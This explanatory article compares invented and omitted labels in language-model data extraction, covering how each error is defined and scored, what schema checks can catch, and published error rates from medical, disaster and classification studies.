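# Invented and omitted labels in data extraction by language models, and what each costs downstream

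## What is the difference between an invented label and an omitted one?

Data extraction turns documents written for people into tables that software can process. Traditionally, office workers read financial filings, insurance claims and government forms and typed the relevant values into a database (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026, *ExtractBench*). Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, now do part of this reading.

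To extract data from a document, a language model receives the document together with a schema, which lists the fields to fill and the type and permitted values of each. Some fields accept any text or number. Others have a closed vocabulary, which programmers call an enum. *Enumerated and constant values*, part of the documentation for JSON Schema, a standard way of writing schemas, describes an enum as a finite set of acceptable values. The language model returns a filled-in record. Thousands of such records make a table, which becomes the input to a downstream model, meaning a statistical estimate, a simulation or a decision model. The original documents are usually not used at this stage.

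An invented label is a category that the source does not support, while an omitted label is a field that the model left empty even though the source gives its value. Which error does more damage depends on how the downstream model handles false categories and missing values. Measuring either error requires a definition precise enough to count cases consistently.

### One outbreak report, four fields

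A hypothetical report from a district health office reads, "Thirty-four children fell ill with vomiting and diarrhoea after a village fete on 6 June. Laboratory results are pending." An epidemiologist who collects such reports wants four fields from each.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Age group | child; child under 5; child 5 to 17; adult; adult 65 or over; null |
| Setting | school; care home; hospital; household; public event; null |
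| Severity | mild; moderate; severe; null |
| Cases | any whole number; null |

A careful human reader would enter "child", "public event", null and 34. Values that human annotators assign this way are called reference labels, and evaluators score the model's output against them. Null is correct for severity because vomiting and diarrhoea can pass in a day or put a child in hospital, and the report doesn't indicate which happened. Null is this schema's escape value, a permitted entry for declining to answer.

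A model's entries can compare with the report in the following ways.

| In the report | Model's entry | Name | Passes a check against the schema? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thirty-four" | cases: 34 | correct entry | yes |
| nothing on severity | severity: null | correct blank | yes |
| "a village fete" | setting: null | omitted label | yes |
| "Thirty-four" | cases: 43 | wrong value | yes |
| nothing on severity | severity: self-limiting | invented: out-of-schema label | no |
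| nothing on severity | severity: mild | invented: unsupported label | yes |
| "children" | age group: child under 5 | invented: over-specific label | yes |

A value is wrong when the report gives the correct answer and the model records a different one. "School" as the setting would also be a wrong value, because the report gives the setting of the outbreak as a fete. A reviewer with the document can correct 43 to 34 but can only replace "mild" with a blank.

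The out-of-schema label, "self-limiting", is not on the list and has no basis in the report. Other entries can be off the list but still have a basis. A model that writes "village fete" under setting has broken the schema without inventing anything, and a program could map the phrase to "public event". *HUGO-CS* (2026), which presents a dataset on cold spray (a way of coating surfaces with metal powder), describes a similar ambiguity with whole fields. An unexpected field in the model's output might hold information nobody wanted, or a wanted value under the wrong name. When a record had an unexpected field and was missing an expected one, the researchers compared the field names by string similarity and moved the value to the missing field if the best match scored 0.8 or higher.

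Over-specific labels are harder to judge because part of the label is true. The report supports "child" but not "under 5". Medical coders can stop at the level of detail that the record supports. Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* explains that in ICD-10-CM, the diagnosis codes that US hospitals use, "not otherwise specified" marks a record with too little information for a narrower code. The outbreak schema also allows this, because it lists "child" alongside the narrower age bands. Without "child", a model would have to choose an unsupported band or return null and lose the information in the report. The categories can also overlap, as with "toddler", which would be both over-specific and out-of-schema.

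### Null and missing fields

Most extraction output comes as JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. A model can write the field name with null beside it or leave the name out. According to JSON Schema's *null* page, null is not equivalent to an absent field. *Optional vs null*, a guide from the software maker dottxt, gives one reading of the difference, in which an absent field means that nobody asked or that the question does not apply, while null means that somebody asked and the answer is unknown.

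Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, build their scoring on this distinction. (Their benchmark comes from the company Contextual AI. It shares its name, and nothing else, with the one by Zhang and colleagues, who work for a seller of extraction software.) They assign every field one of three states:

- present, when the field holds data;
- null, when the field is explicitly empty;
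- missing, when the field does not appear in the output.

They count an omission when the reference has a value and the field is missing from the output. They count a hallucination, meaning information the model fabricated, when the reference is null and the output has a value. An incorrectly extracted value is an accuracy error. They argue for counting hallucinations and omissions separately because a hallucination may put false information into a pipeline while an omission loses true information, but they did not measure these effects.

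Read strictly, that rule for omissions does not cover a model that writes an explicit null where the source has a value, as when the fete became a null in the outbreak table. But Ferguson and colleagues also define omission more broadly, as missing a value that exists, which clearly includes such a null. Zhang and colleagues score an absent field and an explicit null the same way. The epidemiologist loses the same information in both cases, so both count as omitted labels.

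An absent field is ambiguous to whoever cleans the data. In *HUGO-CS*, it could mean that the article lacked the information and the model dropped the field instead of returning an empty value, or that the model missed information that was in the article. Where the model had answered "false" to a related yes-or-no field, the researchers assumed the article lacked the information. Without such a clue, someone has to check the article.

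### How "hallucination" relates to "invented label"

Many researchers would call an invented label a hallucination, but they do not agree on what the word covers. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call this disagreement a main obstacle to measuring hallucination. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the input, and they distinguish it from factual error. Under that definition, an invented label is a hallucination even when it is true. If all thirty-four children were in fact under five, "child under 5" would be accurate but still invented, because nobody could have learned it from the report.

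Other papers define hallucination more broadly. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into eleven types, including "baseless information", which the input does not support, and "information omission", where the output lacks details needed for a complete account. A total under that scheme therefore combines invented and omitted labels. *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on questions about products in shopping livestreams, reports a "structured hallucination rate" that covers answers given when the evidence called for abstention, wrong values given when the evidence supplied the right one, and citations of sources the model never received. Refusals to answer answerable questions count toward a separate rate. The calculation excludes outputs that break the schema, so it might never count an out-of-schema label.

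The closest match to "invented label" is what Ferguson and colleagues call a hallucination, a value where the reference has none. The match is imperfect, because under their rule "child under 5" would count as an accuracy error, since the reference does have a value for age group. Anyone comparing published hallucination rates first needs to check which errors each rate includes.

### Precision, recall and F1

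The usual scores for extraction come from counting the rows of an error table. Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, set out the bookkeeping in 1993 for the Message Understanding Conferences, where research groups tested their extraction systems on the same texts. An entry is correct or incorrect if both the reference and the output have a value. It is missing if only the reference has one and spurious if only the output does. If both are blank, the field is "noncommittal". Leaving near matches aside for the moment:

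precision = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + spurious)

recall = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + missing)

Precision is the share of the model's entries that are right, and recall is the share of the available values that the model got right. The outbreak table has seven rows, each counted here as one cell. The model filled five of them, one correctly, so precision is 20%. The report supplied a value for four of them (the number twice, the fete and the children), and the model got one of those right, so recall is 25%. The correct blank appears in neither formula. "Child under 5" counts as incorrect here. A more lenient scorer could treat it as a near match, for which Chinchor and Sundheim give half credit. Precision would then rise to 30% and recall to 37.5%.

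F1 combines the two scores into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The formula weights precision and recall equally, so different tables can have the same F1. Suppose 60 of 100 outbreak reports give a severity. Model X enters 45 correct values, omits the other 15 and correctly leaves severity blank for the 40 reports that give none. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 75%. Model Y gets all 60 right but also enters a severity for 20 of the reports that give none, so its precision is 75% and its recall is 100%. Both models have an F1 of 86%, even though X invented no labels and a quarter of the severity labels in Y's table are invented.

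Precision and recall side by side are more informative, but a wrong value lowers both of them, and that can blur the picture again. Chinchor and Sundheim work through three hypothetical systems:

| System | Correct | Near match | Incorrect | Missing | Spurious | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 43% | 33% | 37% |
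| C | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 43% | 27% | 33% |

A and B have the same recall, although A missed nothing and B missed 20 values. B and C have the same precision, although B produced ten spurious entries and C none. That year's official single score at the conference, the share of scored fields with an error, is 73% for all three. Chinchor and Sundheim therefore report three further rates that distinguish the systems: missing values as a share of those available, spurious values as a share of those entered, and incorrect values (counting each near match as half an error) as a share of the fields that both the reference and the system filled.

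Scorers also disagree about whether to count a correct blank. Chinchor and Sundheim left it out because a blank does not show whether the system recognised that there was nothing to enter or failed to find anything. Counting it as correct would have changed the ranking of all 17 systems on one test set from the previous conference. Zhang and colleagues do count it as correct. Under their rule, every single-valued field counts towards both precision and recall, so the two scores differ only where a document contains repeated records, such as the lines of an invoice. Model X would then score 85% on both measures and Model Y 80%. This breaks the tie between them, but precision and recall no longer show which error each model made.

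### What a check against the schema can catch

Software can catch an out-of-schema label without access to the document. It compares the entry with the list of allowed labels and rejects the record because "self-limiting" isn't on it. Constrained decoding prevents such labels by blocking, as the model generates its output, every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, developers using its version need not worry about a missing required field or an invalid enum value. OpenAI also warns that the output can still contain mistakes, and that an input unrelated to the schema can lead to hallucinations because the model will try to fit the schema anyway.

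Comparing entries with the list cannot catch an unsupported "mild", because the check uses only the entry and the schema, and whether a label has support depends on the document. In the finished table, "mild" from a report that gave no severity looks the same as "mild" from a report that described a day of upset stomachs. Strict enforcement may make errors harder to detect. If the software blocks "self-limiting" and the model does not fall back on null, the only entries left are "mild", "moderate" and "severe", all of which pass the check even when the document doesn't support them.

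The people who write the schema and the instructions decide whether a model can return null. OpenAI requires every field to appear in the output but lets developers add null to the types that a field accepts. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of structured output from images, requires models to enter the first value on the list when they cannot extract a required field and the schema sets no default. Models that follow this instruction enter an unsupported label.

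Omitted labels also pass the check, since null is a permitted entry, and a null does not show whether the report lacked a setting or the model overlooked the fete. But an analyst can see the nulls under setting and count them, reread those reports, or choose a statistical method made for missing data. To find the unsupported labels, the analyst would have to reread the reports behind all the filled cells, because nothing in the table marks which labels are unsupported.

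## What do invented fine-grained categories look like?

Most published examples of invented labels are outside the permitted list, because those are easy to find. The examples are therefore a skewed sample, but they show the kind of labels models invent.

### Labels that are not on the list

Zeolites are porous crystals that industry uses as catalysts, and chemists want to extract structured data from the published recipes for making them. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (Rathore, Ray and Kumar, 2025) tested six language models on 1,530 sentences from such recipes. The models had to assign each step one of 16 event types: Add, Age, Calcine, Cool, Crystallize, Dry, Heat, Particle Recovery, React, Rotate, Seal, Set pH, Sonicate, Stir, Transfer or Wash. The basic prompt defined all 16 types and asked only for information that the sentence stated explicitly.

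One sentence begins, "The calcined samples (0.3 g) were dispersed in the ammonium nitrate solution". The reference label is Add, because the annotation scheme treats dispersing a sample in a liquid as a way of adding it, but a model entered "Disperse". Similarly, "mixed" led to a new event type, "Mix". Rathore and colleagues suggest that the models were matching surface words instead of identifying which of the 16 types a verb belonged to. They describe such errors as frequent but give no count.

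Like "village fete" in the outbreak example, "disperse" is a made-up category but not a made-up fact, since the chemists did disperse the samples. The same sentence continues "and then stirred at 500 rpm", and a model made a clearer invention by entering "then" as a duration. The schema allows a duration, but the sentence doesn't give one.

Models that tag customer-service conversations also invent topics. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation*, Kasliwal and Singh (2026) trained three small models to tag conversations between eBay buyers and sellers with any of 112 topics. Some of the topics are very narrow. "Pickup-Availability" applies when a buyer asks about collecting an item, and "Pickup-Availability-Confirmation" applies once the seller says yes. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), produced a topic outside the list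 for 100 of 39,172 test examples, or 0.26%. The 4-billion model did so for 54 examples and the 1-billion model for 42.

Those 100 examples contained 29 different made-up topics. Frequent ones across the three models included "shipping-issue", "shipping-label" and "return-issue". Each combines a subject that the list covers with an ordinary word, in the same hyphenated form as the real topics. Kasliwal and Singh judged most of the made-up topics plausible but could not use them unchanged, so eBay's system maps them to a permitted topic or discards them.

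Newer and much larger models also invent labels. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tests them on SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary in which every concept has a numeric identifier. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet tended to make up realistic identifiers or give real but outdated ones. GPT-5.2 was more likely to ignore the instruction and use codes from another vocabulary, such as LOINC, which covers laboratory tests. A made-up number is harder to spot than a made-up word because few people can tell what a SNOMED CT code means by looking at it.

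In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) provide a complete list of invented labels, which is better evidence than examples that researchers may have picked for being plausible. They asked seven models what the speaker felt in 300 short scenes where somebody speaks indirectly. The permitted answers were joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Of 2,100 answers, 46 (2.2%) were not among these, and GPT-5-mini gave half of those. Two of the 46 were garbled text. The other 44 used 19 labels, including "sarcasm" (ten times), "pride" and "gratitude" (four each), and "disappointment" and "relief" (three each). All 19 are ordinary words that a person might use about the scene.

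### Labels that pass the check

Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, used GPT-4o to turn Austrian medication leaflets into records with 36 fields for a phone app. The dosing fields had no list of permitted labels and could hold any dose, provided that it came from the leaflet. In early tests, GPT-4o returned dosing instructions for specific age groups that the leaflet did not mention. Many leaflets do give doses by age, so a patient could not tell from the form of such an entry that it was invented.

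Kirchsteiger and colleagues blame their early prompts for most of this, and they reduced it by telling the model to answer "None" when the leaflet had no information. Their later test on ten leaflets shows that an automatic check can miss errors in content. The records for all ten passed, although the precautions field was right in only two, mostly because the model had grouped the information wrongly.

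Kamen (2025), in *Order from Chaos*, measured labels on and off the list together. Ten models sorted 8,660 texts, mostly news, into 690 categories that the advertising industry uses for web content. The prompt forbade categories outside the list and offered "None" for texts that fitted nowhere. Kamen defines two ratios for each text:

hallucination ratio = categories that are not on the list ÷ all categories the model assigned

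inflation ratio = categories the model assigned ÷ categories the human annotators assigned

The annotators assigned an average of 4.01 categories per text. Kamen reports each model's average instead of its inflation ratio, so the inflation column below shows that average divided by 4.01.

| Model | Categories per text | Hallucination ratio | Inflation ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 120B | 5.36 | 0.7% | 1.34 | 47% |
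| Grok | 5.23 | 1.0% | 1.30 | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.32 | 1.1% | 1.58 | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 6.21 | 1.1% | 1.55 | 45% |
| GPT 20B | 5.41 | 1.3% | 1.35 | 47% |
| Mistral | 8.81 | 1.6% | 2.20 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.73 | 2.1% | 1.43 | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.02 | 2.2% | 1.25 | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.08 | 5.4% | 1.77 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.51 | 5.9% | 2.62 | 40% |

All ten models assigned more categories than the annotators did, and nearly all of the extra categories were on the list. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest hallucination ratio, but it still averaged 9.91 listed categories per text, about two and a half times the human figure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these levels are probably out of date.

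A surplus category can be correct. If an article covers a football club's debts and the annotator entered only a football category, a model that adds a business category is right to do so. The models also worked down from broad categories to narrow ones, so they could enter both a category and its parent. Kamen defines a second version of the inflation ratio that drops the parent. The ratio can also miss invented categories, because a model that replaced every correct category with a wrong one would have a ratio of exactly 1.

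### Why a proofreader would miss them

Most of these labels use real words from the field and take the same form as the true labels. "Disperse" is a short verb like "Stir", and "shipping-label" is hyphenated like "Pickup-Location". They tend to be about as detailed as the true labels or slightly more so. "Disappointment" is a particular kind of sadness, and a dose for one age group is a detail that a careful coder would add if the leaflet gave it. Exceptions include "then" as a duration and "shipping-issue", which looks vaguer than the topics eBay had defined. But someone proofreading a column that read Add, Stir, Disperse, Dry would have no reason to question "Disperse" without the list of true labels.

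### When is a narrower label a fair inference?

A useful extraction has to allow some conclusions that a careful reader would draw but the text doesn't spell out. Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, asked seven models to estimate from social media posts about conjunctivitis (pink eye), among other things, how many people had it. For a post that described a household "filled with sick kids", one model gave the number affected as "3-5 (assuming a typical number of children in a household)".

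One way to judge such an entry is to ask whether it could be false even if the source is true as written. The post would fit a household with two sick children or six. It supports only "more than one", and anything more specific in the entry came from the model's assumption about typical households.

| Words in the post | GPT-4's number | Do the words settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "She ended up spreading it to big sister and me!" | 3 | yes: the child, her sister and the writer |
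| a virus "has ran through my household" | 5 | no: households differ in size |
| "lotta peeps" at Yellowstone National Park | hundreds | no: dozens would also fit |

The number 3 doesn't appear in the first post, but it is a fair inference because anyone can work it out from the people mentioned. The 5 is a guess, even if it is right.

Specialist knowledge can also justify a label if it concerns what words mean rather than what usually happens. A chemist who reads "calcined" can record the sample as heated, because calcining means heating to a high temperature. Recording a particular temperature because most laboratories use it would be an invention.

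This test is stricter than some projects need. Deiner and colleagues wanted estimates, so their prompt required an actual number, based partly on the likely population of the place, and ruled out answers such as "low" or "high". The model that wrote "3-5" was following instructions. The guesses may be good enough for ranking outbreaks by size, since GPT-4's numbers correlated at 0.98 to 1.0 with those of human raters. But the same prompt told the models not to guess at location, so one record could combine a place taken from the post with a case count that was partly assumed. The "3-5" answer included its assumption, but a bare 5 in a column of case counts looks like something the post's writer reported. Schema designers can avoid this confusion by keeping estimated and reported numbers in separate fields.

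Projects don't always make clear which inferences they want. Rathore and colleagues criticise models both for filling in implicit information that the annotators had deliberately excluded and for missing implicit details that humans recognise from knowledge of the field. Both criticisms may be justified in individual sentences, but a model can only satisfy them if the instructions explain which implicit details to include.

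Comparing a model's label with the reference label doesn't settle the matter either. Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *OAEI-LLM-T*, studied ontology matching, in which a system pairs each concept in one structured vocabulary with its equivalent in another. In their example, the correct match for "Chair" in a vocabulary about conferences is "Chairman". They sort the wrong answers into four kinds:

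- align-up, where the answer is broader than the correct one ("ConferenceRole");
- align-down, where it is narrower ("SessionChair");
- false, where it is plainly wrong ("ConferenceFurniture");
- disputed, where somebody could defend it ("ConferenceChair").

In a test of ten models on vocabularies of human and mouse anatomy, the models' incorrect matches were usually close to the right answer. Very few were classed as false. Most were disputed or too narrow ("align-down"), and a few were too broad ("align-up"). The exact split is uncertain because GPT-4o, one of the ten models tested, sorted the errors.

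Align-down is the published category closest to an over-specific label, but it means that an answer is narrower than the reference answer, not that it is narrower than the source document. If the outbreak report had mentioned "toddlers" and the annotator had entered "child", then "child under 5" would be an align-down answer and still be correct. Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that reference answers can be faulty, so a reviewer has to check the document before calling a narrow label over-specific.

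### Invention or a gap in the schema?

Flaws in the schema may cause some off-list labels. If the outbreak schema had no entry for public events, a model that wrote "village fete" would have exposed a real gap. Kamen argues that even 690 categories are too few for the variety of real texts. The eight emotions in the test by Chun and colleagues include no pride or guilt, and the human annotators, who had to use the same eight, struggled too. All three annotators agreed on 14% of the scenes, and on 31% each chose a different emotion.

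The frequency of an off-list label is a poor guide to whether the list is missing a category. The most frequent one in that test was "sarcasm", which is a way of speaking and not a feeling. Adding it to the list would let models avoid choosing a feeling. "Disperse" could appear wherever a recipe contains "dispersed", although the label Add already covers it.

An off-list label exposes a gap in the list if the document supports it, it is the kind of value the field is meant to hold, and no permitted label covers the same thing. "Pride" meets these conditions when the speaker in the scene really is proud. "Sarcasm" is the wrong kind of value for its field, and "Disperse" duplicates a permitted type. A dose for an age group not mentioned in the leaflet has no support, even if a field for that age group might be useful. "Shipping-issue" would expose a gap if buyers were raising problems that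 none of the 112 topics described, but somebody would have to read the messages to find out.

Running a second model does not replace that reading. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) compares two models that extracted relations, such as who owns what, from reports by Volvo and Elekta. With a schema the researchers wrote by hand, one model used relation types outside it at a rate of 7.3% for Volvo and 10.6% for Elekta, and the other never did. So a model could stay within the schema, but the schema may still have lacked types for some facts in the reports. The second model may have dropped those facts or forced them into types that fitted badly. When the researchers derived the schema from each report instead, neither model left it. This result is consistent with gaps in the hand-written schema, but it is weak evidence of them, because a schema derived from a document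 will nearly always cover what the document contains.

A badly drawn list can also cause disagreement among labels that are all permitted. *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts tweets about disasters into ten categories. One tweet reads, "We urgently need food and water. Red Cross is coming to help." The reference label is the category for urgent needs, but GPT-4 and a model trained for the task both chose the one for rescue and donations. Neither label is invented, since the tweet supports both, but the schema allows only one. The paper also shows a model answering "Support and Solidarity" where the scheme has "sympathy_and_support". That prompt left out the list, so the model did not have the approved wording.

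Sometimes the list lacks a label for missing information. The conjunctivitis prompt offered only four levels of severity (mild, moderate, strong and severe), although the human raters could also choose "not specified". For a tweet that only joked that somebody would soon be spreading pink eye, GPT-4 gave the severity as "not specified", which was correct but not on the list. Constrained decoding would have forced it to pick one of the four levels. The prompt also required a number for how many people were affected, and GPT-4 entered 1.

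## Which error do models make more often?

In most published counts, language models omit labels far more often than they invent them. Many of these counts come from medicine, where researchers have tested whether a model can copy sample sizes, treatments and outcomes out of studies. Researchers need these values for systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question, and meta-analyses, which combine the results statistically. But a model can invent a value only where the source gives none, and some of the tests contain few such blanks or none at all. When researchers divide omissions by the number of values the source gives, and inventions by the number of blanks, the ranking often reverses.

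### Counts from medical reviews

*What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) reports the largest of these counts. The study compared three models' output on 58 reports of clinical trials on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics with values that people had extracted from the same reports. Over all models and prompts, it counted about 22,200 errors, of which 19,470 (88%) were missing fields. Another 2,296 were incorrect values, such as 32 patients for a control group that had 17. In 267 cases the entry was too vague, and in 163 it had the wrong unit.

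The prompt greatly affected how much the models left out. When Li and colleagues named the outcomes that a particular meta-analysis needed, such as bone density at the hip, recall rose by about 15% on average and precision barely fell. Some of the omissions therefore occurred because the prompt hadn't specified which outcomes the researchers wanted.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, separated missing, incorrect and fabricated entries. Their three models read 36 studies on the treatment of sepsis. Each model had to fill 504 cells of background information, such as the study design and the patients' characteristics, and 208 cells of outcomes, such as deaths. These are the errors from the first session with the basic prompt, leaving aside a few of other kinds:

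| Model | Cells | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | background | 46 | 21 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | background | 15 | 17 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | background | 13 | 26 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | outcomes | 62 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | outcomes | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | outcomes | 136 | 5 | 1 |

Missing entries outnumber fabricated ones in every row, by 298 to 19 in total. The same was true with the two other prompts that Oami and colleagues tried. The counts were closest for Gemini's background entries, with 13 missing and 11 fabricated. Gemini also left out 136 of the 208 outcomes, but that number fell to 73 when the researchers asked it to review and improve its answer.

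Both studies came out in 2026, but the models they tested are out of date. Oami and colleagues ran theirs in May and June 2024. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 in April 2025.

Newer models also seem to omit more than they invent in this kind of work, although the evidence is thinner. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are about a year old, on eight papers about repeat knee-ligament surgery in children. Each paper had 48 fields, and both models were fully correct in 315 of the 384 total (82%). Vivekanantha and colleagues report that most errors were omissions of minor details. However, they graded each entry as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and counted an average without its range as partially correct. Many of the omissions were therefore gaps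 within an entry rather than empty fields, and the grades do not separate inventions from other wrong answers.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) examines long written answers instead of extracted fields, comparing models' answers about cancer papers with those of experts. Of GPT-5's 75 answers, 67 left out something that the experts had included, and none contained a hallucination or distortion.

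The balance between omissions and inventions also depends on how a study names its error categories. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, checked 173 fields that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, had filled from 24 articles about Covid-19 measures. They found eight missing values, two hallucinations and 37 "major errors", a category that included listing interventions or outcomes that the article had not evaluated. Such listings would also be invented labels, so the true number of inventions could be well above two.

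### Each error needs its own denominator

Suppose a set of documents has 1,000 fields to fill. The documents give a value for 900 of them and nothing for the other 100. A model omits 90 values and invents 40. Omissions make up 69% of these errors (90 of 130), which suggests a cautious model. The rates suggest otherwise:

omission rate = omitted values ÷ fields with a value in the source = 90 ÷ 900 = 10%

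invention rate = blanks the model filled ÷ fields with no value in the source = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%

The model omits one in ten of the values it should extract, but invents a value for four in ten of the fields it should leave blank. It makes more omissions than inventions in total only because there were nine times as many values to extract as fields to leave blank.

If the same model then reads mostly blank documents, the mix of errors changes greatly even if the model behaves the same way. The table below assumes that both rates stay the same and that every other entry is right.

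| | Mostly filled | Mostly blank |
|---|---|---|
| Fields with a value | 900 | 300 |
| Fields with no value | 100 | 700 |
| Omitted | 90 | 30 |
| Invented | 40 | 280 |
| Omission rate | 10% | 10% |
| Invention rate | 40% | 40% |
| Omissions as a share of both errors | 69% | 10% |
| Inventions as a share of the model's entries | 5% | 51% |

The last row shows the share of filled cells that have no value in the source document, which matters to anyone who uses the finished table. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, use a measure of this kind for data on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. Their "factual rate" is the share of the model's entries for which the reference also has a value. Precision has the same denominator. Both measures depend on how many blanks the documents contain, so a 5% share of invented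 entries in one archive is a poor guide to the share in a sparser one. The invention rate may also change between archives, but not merely because one has more blanks.

Over-specific labels fall outside both rates, because neither the source nor the model leaves the field blank.

Shares of errors can also mislead in a comparison of two systems on the same documents. *ArticleMiner* (2026) describes a system for extracting data from scientific papers. With a Claude Sonnet model, the system made 1,721 errors on one set of tables, and 92.1% of them were omissions. When the same model worked from a prompt with a few examples, it made 2,697 errors, of which 75.5% were omissions. ArticleMiner therefore had a larger share of omissions but fewer of them, about 1,590 compared with 2,040.

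### Radiology reports: both rates for 13 models

The best recent comparison is Sinha and McDonald's *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (October 2026). Physicians wrote 614 questions after reading why a patient was sent for a scan but without seeing the report on it, so 154 of the questions unintentionally had no answer in the report. The models had to copy the exact words that answered each question or mark it as unanswerable.

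On average, the 13 models wrongly declined to answer 8.7% of all questions and answered another 4.4% that were unanswerable, so two thirds of these errors were omissions. But as a share of each type of question, false answers were more common. The models declined 11.7% of the answerable questions and answered 17.5% of the unanswerable ones. Ten of the 13 had a higher rate of false answers than of omissions, all except Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Ministral 3 14B.

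Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models in the test, made almost equal numbers of the two errors. It gave 25 false answers (a rate of 16.2%) and declined 26 questions that it could have answered (5.7%).

A combined score would not have revealed such differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had nearly the same F1 (0.717 and 0.710), but Maverick answered 22.7% of the unanswerable questions and Sonnet answered 11.7%. Sinha and McDonald recommend publishing both error rates beside F1.

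Their test differs from filling in a table, because the models dealt with one question at a time and had an explicit way to decline each one. A schema with dozens of fields could produce different rates. (Tests in which every field is unanswerable isolate the tendency to fill blanks, but they cannot measure omissions.)

### Disaster reports: an event where there was none

In *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records*, Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn documents from a United Nations archive into records of floods, earthquakes and other disasters, each with a hazard type, dates and places. If a passage described no specific, verifiable event, the model was supposed to return an empty list.

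To test this, annotators read 217 passages. They found at least one qualifying event in 171 and none in 42, and were unsure about four, which the researchers counted with the 42. GPT-5 reported an event in 11 of these 46 passages (23.9%) and missed the events in 6 of the 171 (3.5%). All ten models had a higher rate of false events than of missed ones:

| Model | Reported an event where there was none (of 46) | Missed the events (of 171) |
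|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11 (23.9%) | 7 (4.1%) |
| GPT-5 | 11 (23.9%) | 6 (3.5%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 (28.3%) | 11 (6.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 (23.9%) | 12 (7.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 (23.9%) | 11 (6.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11 (23.9%) | 9 (5.3%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 (30.4%) | 3 (1.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 (19.6%) | 22 (12.9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16 (34.8%) | 4 (2.3%) |
| Mistral Large | 14 (30.4%) | 36 (21.1%) |

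Claude Haiku 4.5's results closely resemble the worked example. Omissions made up 71% of its errors (22 of 31), but the model was more likely to report an event in a passage that had none than to miss a real event.

A false event here may still be a real disaster. The rules exclude forecasts, exercises and passing mentions, so a model could have reported a real flood that the passage described in too little detail to qualify.

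How the researchers chose the passages probably also inflates the false-event rates. They drew 167 of the 217 from documents in which an earlier run of GPT-5 had reported an event. The annotators found no clear event in ten of those 167 passages, and these ten are among the 46. The sample therefore has an unusually high proportion of passages that GPT-5 had got wrong, and these may be hard for other models too.

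The published numbers allow a rough correction for that earlier run. GPT-5 reported an event in those ten passages and in none of the other 36, and it missed the events in three of the 171. Weighting the sample to match all 10,000 documents in the run gives a false-event rate of between 1% and 2% and a miss rate of about a quarter, though the miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on three passages. Still, GPT-5 may well have omitted events more often than it invented them across the archive, even with the right denominators.

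The test also leaves out omissions caused by truncating documents. The models and the annotators saw only the first 12,000 characters of each document, while the median length in the archive was about 30,000. An event described after that point did not count as missed.

### Reference labels with few blanks

An evaluator can count inventions only in fields that the reference set marks as blank, and many reference sets have few or no such fields. Li and colleagues recorded only the measurements that the original meta-analyses had used. They divided their "hallucinated" category into wrong values, wrong units and vague entries, and did not separately count filled fields that should have stayed empty. Their 88% therefore shows that omissions far outnumber wrong values, but it gives very little evidence about how omissions compare with inventions.

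Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, had the same problem with breast cancer reports. Experts labelled only the fields for which a report gave a value, which came to 6,651 fields in 90 real reports, or an average of 74 of the schema's 229 fields per report. Many of the other fields would not apply to a given report, but the reference had no labels for them, so it couldn't be used to identify values that a model had wrongly filled in. Hart and Bergamaschi therefore published only recall for the real reports. Recall ranged from 61.8% to 87.7% across seven models.

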